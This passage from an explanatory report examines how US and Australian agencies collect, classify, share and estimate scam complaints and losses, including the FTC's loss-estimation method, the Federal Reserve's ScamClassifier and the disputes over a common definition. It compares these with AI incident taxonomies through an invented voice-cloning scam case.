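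This helps explain the conflicting evidence on age. Anderson found no significant link between a victim's age and the likelihood of complaining, and Bagdoyan told Congress that older adults are less likely to report scams. But in 2024 the FTC received more fraud reports per head from people aged 60 and over than from younger adults. About 74% of those reports mentioned no loss. Older people seem to readily report scams they spot, but that is little evidence of how often they report the ones they fall for.

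Some of the worst losses reach the FTC only because someone else, such as a son, daughter or carer, reports them. In 2024, other people filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, a far higher share than in any other age group. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for all loss reports in that age group. Victims who have no one to file for them may be missing from the data.

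### Correcting the counts with weights

Raval's method also offers a way to adjust complaint data. In any zip code:

victims per head = complaints per head × (victims / complaints)

An agency can count complaints per head, but it has to estimate how many victims there are for each complaint. Raval's model predicts that number from an area's demographics. He scaled the predictions so that the median zip code has a weight of 1, and then multiplied each area's complaint rate by its weight. Half of all zip codes have a weight between 0.86 and 1.19, so the adjustment changes their rates by at most 19%. The median weight for majority-Black zip codes is 1.97, so a complaint from a typical one counts about twice as much as a complaint from the median zip code. In Los Angeles, Malibu and Santa Monica have weights below 1, and South Central and East LA have weights above 2.

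The adjustment changes estimates of who suffers from fraud. Raval applied it to all fraud complaints that Sentinel received in 2015. Before weighting, areas where almost all residents are Black had complaint rates 30% to 40% higher than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, their implied rate of victimisation was about 3.5 times as high. Almost entirely Hispanic areas had about half the complaint rate of areas with no Hispanic residents, but an implied victimisation rate 10% higher.

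The weights come from nine cases, and nobody knows how well they fit other frauds. DeLiema and Witt describe a later study in which Raval compared victims directly across communities. It too found much more victimisation in majority-Black areas for most frauds. But it found 14% less victimisation in entirely Hispanic areas than in areas with no Hispanic residents, whereas the weights had implied more. This may be because the later study covered a different mix of frauds, but a result that changes direction between studies is a weak basis for deciding where to send investigators.

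Weighting complaints also can't supply missing information. If nobody in a neighbourhood complains about a scam, the weighted count is still zero. Counting one complaint twice doesn't provide the phone number or company name that a second victim might have given.

### How the FTC estimates total losses

Each year the FTC tries to work out how much money older Americans really lose to fraud. People aged 60 and over reported losses of about $3 billion in 2025. The FTC's estimate of the true figure is between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*. (Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion.)

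The FTC set out the method in detail for 2024. It takes its reporting rates from Raval's nine cases: an average of 2.0% where victims lost less than $1,000 on average, and 6.7% where they lost more. It then divides the losses that people of all ages reported by these rates. They reported $154 million in losses under $1,000 and $12.6 billion in larger ones:

$154 million / 0.02 + $12.6 billion / 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

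The low estimate differs in one assumption, that everybody who lost $10,000 or more filed a report. Those losses came to $11.8 billion, which now needs no adjustment, and the remaining $791 million lies between $1,000 and $10,000:

$154 million / 0.02 + $791 million / 0.067 + $11.8 billion ≈ $31.3 billion

For older adults, the same two calculations gave $81.5 billion and $10.1 billion. The FTC calls the low estimate very conservative, and it is hard to believe that every large loss reaches Sentinel. But there is little evidence for any particular reporting rate for large losses. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, while losses of that size made up 93% of the money people reported losing in 2024. Almost all of the difference between the two estimates therefore comes from a group of victims whose reporting rate nobody has measured.

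Actual losses could exceed the high estimate. The FTC's 6.7% reporting rate matches the unweighted average of three cases, and MoneyNow, by far the smallest, pulls that average up. Pooling the victims of all three cases gives a rate of 3.9%, which would raise the estimate for all ages from $196 billion to about $330 billion. The 2.0% rate for small-loss cases depends even more on a single case, PHLG. Without it, the average drops to about 0.26%.

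Other errors could make the high estimate too high. Raval's ratios are shares of people, but the FTC applies them to money. If the people who lost the most are also the most likely to report, Sentinel contains a larger share of the losses than of the victims. The FTC also holds the reporting rates constant, so its estimate rises when more victims report, even if fraud hasn't increased. If a better website leads one more person to report a $5,000 loss, the estimate rises by about $75,000.

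The trend therefore needs as much care as the level. ADvancing States' *FTC Issues Annual Report to Congress* puts the high estimate for older adults at $48 billion for 2022, and ABA Banking Journal's *FTC* (2024) puts it at $61.5 billion for 2023. By 2025 it was about two and a half times the 2022 figure. Much of the growth in reported losses comes from a few very large ones. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that 6% of the older people who reported losing money in 2025 had lost at least $100,000, and that they accounted for 70% of the total. The estimate depends heavily on how many people with losses that large report them in a given year.

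Other estimates use a single multiplier. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the losses reported to IC3 by 7.1 to estimate total losses of $148.2 billion for 2025. This assumes that IC3 receives reports of about 14% of the money lost, which is close to the Justice Department's 15%. The result falls within the FTC's range for 2024, but that range is so wide that this is weak confirmation. A single multiplier also ignores how much reporting varies between frauds, which was by a factor of about 400 across Raval's nine cases.

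For AI, the gap between harms and complaints could well be wider. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and a person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may blame the illness. Even people who know they have lost money can miss AI's role in it. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which matches the AI-related losses in IC3's data multiplied by the same 7.1. That multiplier adjusts for victims who don't report, but not separately for those who report the fraud without realising that AI was involved. Small harms spread across millions of users are the most likely to go unreported, as they were in Case B.

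## Why do complaint categories break down?

Staff have to categorize a complaint before they can count it or send it to the right investigator. In its 2025 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that agencies' categories often fail. People pick the wrong category or can't find the right one, agencies use the same word for different things, and categories go out of date.

### Wrong choices and missing categories

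IC3 dropped its menu of crime types because people chose the wrong ones. According to Bagdoyan, those mistakes could send complaints to the wrong place for investigation. FBI officials told the auditors that they could add a menu of scam types, but analysts would still have to check the answers, so the menu would probably save little work.

Victims choose the wrong category because they know what happened to them but not what investigators call it, and because many scams fit more than one category. Someone who falls in love with a man online and puts her savings into his fake trading site could reasonably report a romance scam or an investment scam. An analyst who reads the narratives can classify such cases consistently, but this takes a lot of labour. If sorting each complaint took two minutes, the roughly one million complaints IC3 received in 2025 would take about 33,600 hours, or a year's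 work for about 19 people.

The CFPB's complaint form often lacks the right category. Even where people can choose "Fraud or Scam", a romance scam and a fake tech support call get the same label. CFPB officials told the auditors that adding scam types would require a feasibility study, user tests, and significant changes to the agency's systems and to how it reports, publishes and shares data. Their caution is understandable, since the FTC's redesign changed what people reported, but as a result the form changes much more slowly than scams do.

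The CFPB uses software to find likely scams in complaint narratives. The model flagged 3,210 complaints from 2023, but it covers only person-to-person payment apps, so it excludes victims who paid by bank wire or gift card. The FTC also applies machine learning to the narratives to check that each complaint is in the right category, because it receives more reports every year.

### Clashing terms and ageing categories

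The FTC treats "fraud" and "scam" as synonyms. The FBI generally calls it fraud when a criminal moves money without the victim's permission, and a scam when the criminal persuades the victim to make the payment or hand over personal information. FTC officials said they don't track the difference because the harm is the same. The FBI said it sometimes mixes the terms, but that this has no significant effect on investigations.

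Federal law generally does not require a bank to refund a payment that the customer authorised, even if a criminal tricked her into making it. A total that combines authorised and unauthorised payments can't show how many victims are in that position.

The FBI's distinction is also hard to apply to some cases. Suppose a caller persuades a man to read out his banking password and then empties his account. This fits both categories, since the man willingly gave up the information, as in a scam, but never authorised the transfer, as in fraud.

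At the GAO's request, each agency estimated how many scam complaints it had received in 2023. They counted quite different things.

| Agency | What it counted | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Scam complaints in which the victim gave a dollar loss | 589,355 | $10.55 billion |
| FTC | Imposter, lottery and investment complaints, which often involve a payment to a scammer | More than 280,000 | More than $7.8 billion |
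| CFPB | Complaints that software linked to scams on person-to-person payment apps | 3,210 | No estimate |

The FBI's count is about 180 times the CFPB's. The gap reflects what each agency could search for as well as how many scam victims contacted it.

In 2015 a group of experts from government, universities and nonprofits, including the FBI and FTC, published a common taxonomy for fraud. The FTC does not use it in its complaint reports. Officials told the GAO that the taxonomy no longer covers the full range of scams and that its types of imposter scam are out of date. The taxonomy's age may not be the only reason, because adopting it would also have meant giving up categories the FTC already used to track trends.

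The FTC reviews its list of complaint categories and retires those that are no longer relevant. It updated the list in October 2024, according to *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). Each update makes the categories fit current scams better but makes older totals harder to compare with newer ones.

### The Federal Reserve's ScamClassifier

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has tried to fix this problem for the payments industry. Its *Defining Scams to Improve Fraud Mitigation* explains that banks had reported worries about growing losses from scams, which were hard to measure because the industry used several definitions of a scam. The Federal Reserve convened a group of payments and fraud experts, which did not include the FBI, FTC or CFPB. In September 2023, the group defined a scam as "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain".

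In June 2024 the group introduced the ScamClassifier, a series of questions for sorting scams. The Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier Model and Definitions* sets out four steps:

1. **Is it a scam?** If the case does not meet the definition, the user turns to an older model for payment fraud, the FraudClassifier.
2. **Who made the payment?** It is "authorised" if the account holder paid, and "unauthorised" if the scammer tricked the account holder into giving access to the account.
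3. **How did the deception work?** Either the victim thought she was buying or selling something ("products or services"), or she trusted someone who was lying about who they were ("relationship and trust").
4. **Which type of scam was it?** There are three types of products or services scam: merchandise, investment, and property sale or rental. The six relationship and trust types cover romance, government, bank and business impostors, fake relatives or friends, and other trusted parties.

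This order works well for the stolen password case. The case is a scam because the caller deceived the man, and the payment is unauthorised because the caller made it. The order also helps when details are unclear, because a bank employee who can't tell whether the caller posed as a bank or another business can still record a relationship and trust scam.

In the Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the scam types are meant to be specific enough not to overlap but broad enough to cover future scams, which is hard to do at once. Under the model's definitions, a transfer in exchange for a product or service belongs in that category whatever the relationship between the two people. If a scammer uses a romance to lead someone to a fake trading site, the case is therefore labeled an investment scam, with no mention of the romance. This makes the sorting consistent,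 but anyone who used the totals to study romance scams would miss some of the most expensive ones.

The Federal Reserve's types also differ from the FTC's. The Federal Reserve puts lottery and prize scams under business impostors, while the FTC has a separate category for sweepstakes and lotteries, so the FTC could not adopt the model simply by renaming its categories.

It is hard to tell how many organisations use the ScamClassifier, because it is voluntary and the Federal Reserve collects no data through it. The Federal Reserve's *User Insights* describes organisations that use the classifier to train staff, direct customers' reports to the right team and compare their losses with others'. But this account comes from several former members of the group that designed the classifier, who are likely to be more enthusiastic about it than most.

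The Federal Reserve also used the nine types in a survey of 403 financial institutions in late 2025. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) found that 69% of institutions had experienced relationship and trust scams and 57% products or services scams. The survey shows that banks can answer questions in these terms, but it does not show that they sort their own cases this way. One chart contradicts the model by labeling a type "Investment Impostor Scam", although the model classes investment scams under products or services.

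Payments NZ, which governs New Zealand's main payment clearing systems, uses the older FraudClassifier, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FraudClassifier model celebrates five-year anniversary with global adoption*. But neither model has become the common vocabulary for payment fraud in the United States. In May 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, named the lack of one as a problem to address, Banking Dive reported.

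### The dispute over a common definition

In April 2025 the GAO recommended that the FBI, FTC and CFPB agree on a definition of scams, either the Federal Reserve's or a new one. Its main argument is that if agencies count different things, the government can't estimate what scams cost the country or tell whether its efforts to reduce them are working. The GAO also argues that a national strategy has to define the problem it is meant to solve.

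The FBI disagreed with the recommendation, the FTC took no position and the CFPB did not comment. Bagdoyan told Congress in March 2026 what the agencies had said since then:

- The FBI accepted that a single definition would be "conceptually beneficial", but said it would be difficult in practice because agencies work under different laws. It has no power to impose a definition on the others and wants any shared framework to be voluntary.
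- The FTC said it had used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades and had established ways of tracking reports. It also objected that the Federal Reserve's definition does not match its legal duty to police a wide range of conduct.
- The CFPB preferred to wait and see what the FBI and FTC did. It also said that it needs agreed definitions before it can carry out the GAO's recommendations.

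The legal objection is fairly weak because the GAO mostly wants a definition for counting cases, rather than for deciding which ones an agency can pursue. An agency could add a label to its statistics without changing its legal powers. The FBI comes close to accepting such a label, since it has offered to explore a shared classification of scam types with the FTC. The FTC's concern about its existing data is more serious, because a new definition could distort trends just as the redesigned website did. Applying both the old and new labels for a few years would reduce that problem but would take extra work.

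A shared definition would achieve little on its own. If all three agencies adopted the Federal Reserve's wording, the CFPB would still have no field for the amount lost, and the FTC would still not track who made the payment. The GAO separately recommended that the agencies collect data in more similar ways, and the FBI agreed with that recommendation.

Bagdoyan said none of the agencies had specified whether their planned work was under way or when it might begin. In October 2026, Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee published an investigation that found the government's response to scams was still fragmented. According to ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026), they urged Congress to pass a pending bill that would require a unified federal strategy.

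### One scam, four records

How a fraud is recorded depends heavily on who classifies it. In an invented example, Ruth, who is 71, gets a phone call in what sounds like her grandson's voice. The caller says the police have arrested him and he needs $9,000 for bail, so she wires it from her checking account. That evening her real grandson calls, and she realises that someone has cloned his voice. She files complaints with the FTC, IC3 and the CFPB, and tells her bank, which uses the ScamClassifier.

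At the FTC, Ruth would choose the imposter category, which accounted for $3.5 billion in reported losses in 2025 (FTC, 2026). She would enter the loss, the payment method and the phone call in separate fields.

At IC3, she would report the loss and what she knew about the account that received the money. An analyst would then assign a crime type based on her narrative. The FBI's list of typical internet crimes includes government impersonation but not fake relatives, so the analyst might choose "confidence/romance".

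The CFPB would want the name of a company that could respond, so Ruth would name her bank. If she filed under checking accounts, she could not mark the case as impersonation. The agency's software would not find it either, because she did not use a payment app.

The bank employee would have the easiest job, because the Federal Reserve's definition of a relative, family or friend scam lists fake arrests as an example.

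| | FTC | IC3 | CFPB | Bank using the ScamClassifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the category | Ruth | An analyst | Ruth | A bank employee |
| Resulting label | Imposter scam | Perhaps confidence/romance | A checking account problem | Scam, authorised payment, relationship and trust, relative/family/friend |
| Amount lost | Separate field | Separate field | Narrative | Outside the classification |
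| That Ruth made the payment herself | Narrative | Narrative | Narrative | Part of the label |
| The cloned voice | Narrative | Narrative, though the FBI may mark the case as AI-related | Narrative | Outside the classification |

A researcher counting impersonation scams would find Ruth's case at the FTC and the bank, could easily miss it at IC3, and would almost certainly miss it in the CFPB's categories. To count voice clones, the researcher would have to read the narratives, and would find the case only if Ruth had mentioned the voice.

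### Sorting AI incidents by cause or by harm

Researchers who sort AI incidents usually work from published accounts and choose the categories themselves. Many use the AI Incident Database, a public collection that in 2024 held more than 750 incidents, with over 3,000 news stories and other reports about them. Some taxonomies sort these incidents by cause, and others by the resulting harm.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies AI incidents by their causes. A coder records what the system was for, such as face recognition, what technology it used, and what technical fault led to the harm, such as bias in the data. News stories often leave these facts out. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), explains that coders therefore mark each answer as "known" or "potential" and save their reasoning with the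 passage that supports it. The simpler causal taxonomy in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose.

In the AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), coders separate tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly. They also separate harm that has happened from harm that may happen later. The MIT repository also has a harm taxonomy, called the domain taxonomy, with seven domains and 24 subdomains.

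Ruth's case is easy to sort by harm under CSET's framework because she has already suffered a tangible financial loss. It fits GMF badly because the voice-cloning software worked as intended. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with deepfakes and other malicious uses, where there may be no technical failure to classify. GMF is more useful when a self-driving car brakes suddenly on a highway, because an engineer needs to know why the car braked and a label such as "physical injury" would not help.

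Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist more easily than several definitions. A definition can create legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company has 10 days to report a death but only two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Two laws with conflicting definitions could leave a company unsure what it must report. Taxonomies like GMF and CSET's create no such duties and serve different purposes, so one database can use both. The dispute over scams is harder to settle partly because the agencies want the same word to serve as both a legal definition and a complaint category.

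Several taxonomies can coexist only if the database keeps the original account, because a coder needs the narrative to apply a new taxonomy and can't reconstruct it from a label such as "imposter scam". Grosz and Raval could sort older FTC complaints into the agency's new categories only because the FTC had kept what people wrote. Even a full narrative may lack a fact that a later taxonomy needs, because nobody asked for it at the time.

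Classifying every incident under more than one taxonomy also takes a lot of work. By 2024, coders had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the GMF taxonomy to 188. At most 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, could therefore have had both labels, which limits what anyone can learn about which causes lead to which harms. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no taxonomy yet covered the whole database.

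Taxonomies of technology go out of date fastest because engineers replace their methods every few years, while injuries and financial losses remain much the same. A list of harms written before the transformer would still work fairly well today. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may even change its model several times during a single long incident, and each version can have its own methods and faults, but the system's purpose is less likely to change.

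The Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier Model* explains that the classifier leaves out the communication method and payment type to avoid this problem. But this makes the categories less informative. Ruth's case would get the same label if the caller had imitated her grandson without voice cloning, so the totals could not show that voice cloning was spreading. Categories that leave out technology can also become outdated, as the imposter types in the 2015 fraud taxonomy did.

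### How accurately can people and software sort?

There is little evidence on accuracy. CSET's researchers repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and instructions so that coders would agree more often. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences.

Intangible harm is especially hard to classify. In one incident, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether this harmed those viewers, harmed society or only created a risk of harm. Paeth and colleagues do not report how often coders agree.

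The GAO's account of IC3's analysts and the software at the FTC and CFPB also gives no error rates. The most useful figure is still the 61% accuracy of Grosz and Raval's language model, compared with 20% for random guessing. Today's language models are much more capable and would very likely do better, but no person or model can reliably classify a complaint that leaves out the deciding fact.

Even a small error rate can ruin the count for a rare category. Suppose an agency receives a million complaints, of which 2,000 involve a cloned voice. Its software finds 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest:

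- correctly flagged: 2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800
- wrongly flagged: 998,000 × 0.01 = 9,980

The agency would report 11,780 cases, almost six times the true number, and about 85% of them would be wrongly flagged. The flagged complaints would still help an investigator, who would have far fewer than a million narratives to read. But the total would be badly misleading as a statistic unless staff checked a sample and corrected for the errors.

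These faults are likely to carry over to AI incident reporting, where people may choose the wrong category even more often. A fraud victim can usually say how the scammer contacted her and how she paid. Someone harmed by an AI system can often describe the harm but will rarely know whether it came from biased data, a software bug or the way a company used the system.

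## What is lost when agencies share reports?

No American agency receives every scam complaint, so investigators rely on the FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network to bring complaints together. Records lose details in the transfer to Sentinel, and some never arrive. Australia combines more kinds of data, including bank records, and publishes how much double counting it removes, but its totals are still hard to compare from year to year.

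### How Consumer Sentinel works

Some people file directly with the FTC, online or by phone, and their answers are in the FTC's format. Others complain to an organisation such as IC3 or a Better Business Bureau, which sends the FTC a copy in the organisation's own format.

FTC staff then map the copy by matching each of the sender's fields and categories to the nearest one in Sentinel. Staff assign complaints from categories with no equivalent to a suitable one where they can, according to Bagdoyan and his colleagues. The FTC has not asked contributors to change their forms to match its own. Changing forms costs money, and each agency collects data for its own purposes.

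A law enforcement agency can join Sentinel by signing a confidentiality and data security agreement. Meyer counted 1,373 member agencies in December 2025. Their staff search the complaints through a secure website, with filters such as the complainant's age. Only about half of complainants give their age in a form the filter can use, according to an FTC newsletter, so an investigator who searches for victims over 70 misses many of them.

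Companies and nonprofits that contribute reports can't search Sentinel, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024*. Western Union, for example, can send in a report about a scammer but can't check whether other victims have named the same person.

Counts of Sentinel's contributors vary because they measure different things:

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | April 2025 | Organisations that contribute complaints to Sentinel |
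| More than 50 others | April 2025 | Organisations that tell people they can file on the FTC's website |
| More than 150 | Autumn 2025 | Sources that provide data in a typical month |
| Nearly 180 | March 2026 | All data sources, including companies that only link to the FTC's website |

The two counts from April 2025 add up to about 100, and the FTC says it added 70 data sources during 2025. The difference between 46 and 180 is therefore partly growth and partly a broader definition. The 180 include Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle, but the FTC told Congress that these companies only host links to its form. Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union sent about 60,000 reports in 2025. Most contributors add little to the totals, because the FTC, the Better Business Bureaus and the FBI supplied more than 75% of Sentinel's fraud complaints in 2024.

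A link can preserve more information than a copied record because the person who follows it answers the FTC's own questions. But new links can also increase the number of complaints even if fraud hasn't risen. Fraud reports rose from 2.6 million to 3 million in 2025, and the 70 new sources may explain some of that increase.

### What drops out

When the FTC maps the CFPB's complaints to its own fields, it records the type of problem but not the amount lost, which appears only in the narrative. Some other contributors have no separate field for the amount lost or the type of scam.

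Ruth, the invented victim who wired $9,000 to a caller with her grandson's voice, complained to the FTC, IC3 and the CFPB. All three complaints could end up in Sentinel. The FTC and IC3 complaints would each show a $9,000 loss, and the CFPB's would show none. Unless somebody matched them, Sentinel would have three complaints and $18,000 in losses from one $9,000 fraud.

When someone files a complaint on behalf of a named business, IC3 deliberately does not send it to Sentinel. These complaints include reports of ransomware, database break-ins and stolen intellectual property. FBI officials told the auditors that sharing them could damage trust in the FBI. This concern is reasonable, since a company may report an attack only if it expects the FBI to keep its name private. But businesses also fall for scams, and the policy can keep those complaints out of Sentinel too.

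IC3 also withholds complaints that it has referred to an FBI field office. The FTC told Congress that Sentinel helps agencies "deconflict", or find out whether someone else is already investigating the same target. The referred complaints are probably among the most useful for this. FBI officials acknowledged that agencies have no formal system for coordinating overlapping investigations.

Sentinel's contents also change over time. Twice a year, the FTC deletes reports more than five years old. In November 2024, it stopped collecting complaints about credit bureaus from the CFPB and the Better Business Bureaus. Complaints about credit reports made up 88% of the CFPB's total in 2025, so roughly 5.8 million complaints probably never reached Sentinel. An analyst who didn't know about the change could mistake the drop in complaints for a large improvement in credit reporting. In spring 2026,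 the FTC wrote that Sentinel had also lost a source when the National Center for Disaster Fraud closed.

Even the recorded losses differ in reliability, because IC3's analysts review the amounts people report, while Sentinel's reports are unverified. FBI officials said that many people overstate their losses, by accident or to get attention faster.

Duplicates make a combined total too high, while missing amounts and withheld complaints make it too low. Nobody has measured these errors well enough to say which is larger. This is one reason the three agencies' estimates of scam complaints can't be added together.

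Bank data suggest that complaints miss a great deal. In reports that financial institutions filed in 2021, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, found $200 billion in suspicious activity involving impersonation. The figure can't replace the complaint totals because it includes duplicates and a suspicious transaction is not necessarily a loss.

### Scattered entry points

At least 13 federal agencies work against scams, and eight of them take complaints from the public. Of those eight, only the FTC, FBI and CFPB contribute to Sentinel. The other five are the Federal Reserve, the Secret Service, Homeland Security Investigations and two bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

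What happens to a complaint depends on where the victim sends it. The Federal Reserve forwards internet fraud to IC3, consumer fraud to the FTC and mail fraud to postal inspectors. The OCC can process complaints about a bank only from that bank's customers, which excludes a victim who banks elsewhere and wants to complain about the scammer's bank. The Secret Service has no formal system for scam complaints, though people can report a crime to a local office.

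Meyer counted at least 176 government complaint systems. Her figure is much higher because it covers every kind of consumer complaint, not just scams, and includes state attorneys general, insurance commissioners, utility commissions and some city offices. She describes a couple who chose a health plan because it covered fertility treatment, then learned it didn't cover the drugs they needed. Maryland's insurance regulator could make the insurer pay, but the couple didn't know it took complaints.

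Scattering complaints across agencies also hides patterns. Suppose 60 people complain about the same fake investment company, but 12 offices receive five complaints each. Five may be too few for anyone to notice a pattern. Meyer found that some consumer protection agencies still kept their complaints in desktop spreadsheets in 2025, where other offices could not easily find them.

There can be good reason to have several agencies. FTC officials told the auditors that no single agency has the legal powers to deal with every type of scam. Multiple entry points do little harm if they lead to the same database, as the FTC's links do, but complaints that stay in one agency's files are a greater problem.

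### Confidential and public databases

The FTC publishes totals, dashboards and articles about new scams, but only law enforcement can search Sentinel for complaints about a particular company. The CFPB's database is public and names companies. From June 2015 to August 2026, it also included narratives from people who agreed to publication, after the CFPB removed their personal details. The CFPB started with more than 7,700 narratives, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Bureau Publishes Thousands of Consumer Complaint Narratives* (2015).

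People can still search the database by company. Cobalt Intelligence's vendor newsletter, *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*, lists fifteen fields that remain, including the issue, the state and how the company responded. The CFPB moved the old narratives to its online reading room for public records. But the public can no longer use new narratives to spot problems that have no category yet, as Meyer did when she searched for the word "human".

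When the CFPB stopped publishing complaint narratives, it argued that they had minimal public value and were unfair to companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). AFSA, a lenders' trade group, agreed in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026) that unchecked narratives too often read as verdicts. It also pointed out that the CFPB still sees every complaint, but journalists, researchers and competitors no longer see the new narratives.

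Supporters of publishing complaints say the process was fairer than an anonymous online review. *Trump CFPB Buries Financial Companies’ Abuses*, by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, notes that companies had two weeks to respond publicly before a complaint appeared. Officials in President Trump's first term had considered ending publication but instead made changes to counter the impression that a complaint proves guilt, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*.

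Several studies of mortgage lending have found that publishing complaints has substantial effects. Dou and Roh found that after the CFPB made its database of complaints about banks public in 2013, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more local mortgage complaints (*Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). The effect was stronger for severe complaints and in areas with more competition among lenders. Unusually high monthly complaint counts also returned to normal faster after publication, which could mean that banks were fixing problems sooner.

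Banks changed their lending too. Mazur (2022) found that banks that had many complaints when the database opened later raised their mortgage approval rates relative to banks with fewer complaints in the same county. The effect was larger for banks under more regulatory scrutiny, so they may have been responding to regulators as well as customers. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks* describes a study by Dou and three other researchers, which found that rival banks also raised their approval rates more in places where complaints about the banks in the database were heavier.

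These three studies are about the 2013 release, which had no narratives, so they mainly support publishing company names and complaint categories, as the CFPB still does. The best evidence on narratives comes from Li, who found that racial disparities in mortgage lending shrank after the CFPB began publishing narratives and company responses in 2015. Because the two appeared together, it is hard to know which mattered.

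Both sides of the debate can cite the drop in applications. Publishing complaints helps borrowers if the complaints reflect how a bank treats its customers, but unfairly hurts the bank if they don't. The results may also not apply to credit reporting, which now accounts for most CFPB complaints, because borrowers can choose their bank but not which credit bureaus keep files on them.

### How Australia combines its data

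Australia also has several places to report a scam, but its National Anti-Scam Centre combines their data. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| Source | Reports | Share with a loss | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scamwatch, the centre's public reporting service | 200,675 | 14.1% | A$334.8 million |
| ReportCyber, a cybercrime reporting site linked to the police | 58,876 | 52.4% | A$774.2 million |
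| Australian Financial Crimes Exchange (AFCX), through which banks share data | 202,943 | 98.4% | A$842.3 million |
| IDCARE, a charity that supports victims of scams and identity theft | 47,589 | 33.3% | A$535.8 million |
| Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial services regulator | 1,565 | Not available | A$135.0 million |
| Adjustments, mainly for duplicates | −30,125 | | −A$438.1 million |
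| **Total** | **481,523** | | **A$2.18 billion** |

Scamwatch mostly hears from people who spotted a scam before losing money, while nearly all the banks' reports involve a loss. Taken alone, the two sources would give very different pictures of scams in Australia.

To remove duplicates, the centre compares Scamwatch with ReportCyber and looks for reports with the same name and loss. Many people contact IDCARE because a bank, the police or another agency sent them there, so the centre also identifies those referrals and removes the overlap.

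The adjustments remove about 6% of the reports but 17% of the losses. This suggests that people who lose a lot of money are more likely to report it in several places, although the centre also removes some unreliable reports of high losses. The American agencies publish no comparable figure for their overlap.

Some duplicates remain because the bank data don't identify customers and probably still overlap with ReportCyber. The problem got worse in 2025, when AFCX stopped disclosing which banks contribute. The centre had used that list to find overlaps with IDCARE. The banks' data, like IC3's business complaints, are shared on condition of secrecy, which makes the totals less reliable.

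The centre's headline claim that 274,577 of the 481,523 reports involved a loss is misleading. The 274,577 is exactly the sum of the loss reports from Scamwatch, ReportCyber, AFCX and IDCARE, so it still includes the duplicates.

Combining the data also makes the categories less precise. The largest category by money lost in 2025 was "other", which covers everything outside the five largest named scam types. Its losses rose by 49.8% to A$872.1 million, more than the A$837.7 million lost to investment scams. About half of the "other" losses came from the banks' data.

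Australia's centre is more open with companies than Sentinel is. By the end of 2025, it had more than 40 data-sharing arrangements with partners, including banks, phone companies, digital platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank that supplies data can therefore also learn from other sources.

### Have Australia's losses really fallen?

Reported losses in Australia rose from A$1.8 billion in 2021 to A$3.1 billion in 2022, then fell to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. They rose 7.8% in 2025 but were still 29.7% below the 2022 peak, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*.

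The centre opened on July 1, 2023, so it can't be responsible for the whole fall in losses between 2022 and 2023. Losses fell more in 2024, by 25.9%. But the number of reports also fell by 17.8%, according to *NASC*, a summary by the finance trade group AFIA, so the average loss per report fell by only about 10%. The fall in reports could mean there were fewer scams or that fewer victims reported them.

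Changes in the sources also affect the trend. The four sources that record whether a report involved a loss had about 39,800 more loss reports in 2025 than in 2024, and the banks accounted for 35,800 of the increase. Because AFCX keeps its contributors secret, outsiders can't tell whether more customers lost money or more banks sent data. Losses reported to ASIC rose by 44.5%, and the centre thinks a simpler online form and one case with many overseas victims may explain the rise.

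Quarterly figures are even easier to misread. Australians reported 60,657 scams and A$248 million in losses in the first quarter of 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Scam losses hit $248m in Q1 as ASIC targets imposter websites*). The number of reports was about half the 2025 quarterly average, and losses were less than half, but the new figures may come from fewer sources.

In a more extreme example, an annual estimate of New Zealand's scam losses fell from NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million in 2026. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) attributes the fall to a new method, based on just 90 survey answers. The share of adults who had encountered a scam barely changed, rising from 82% to 83%.

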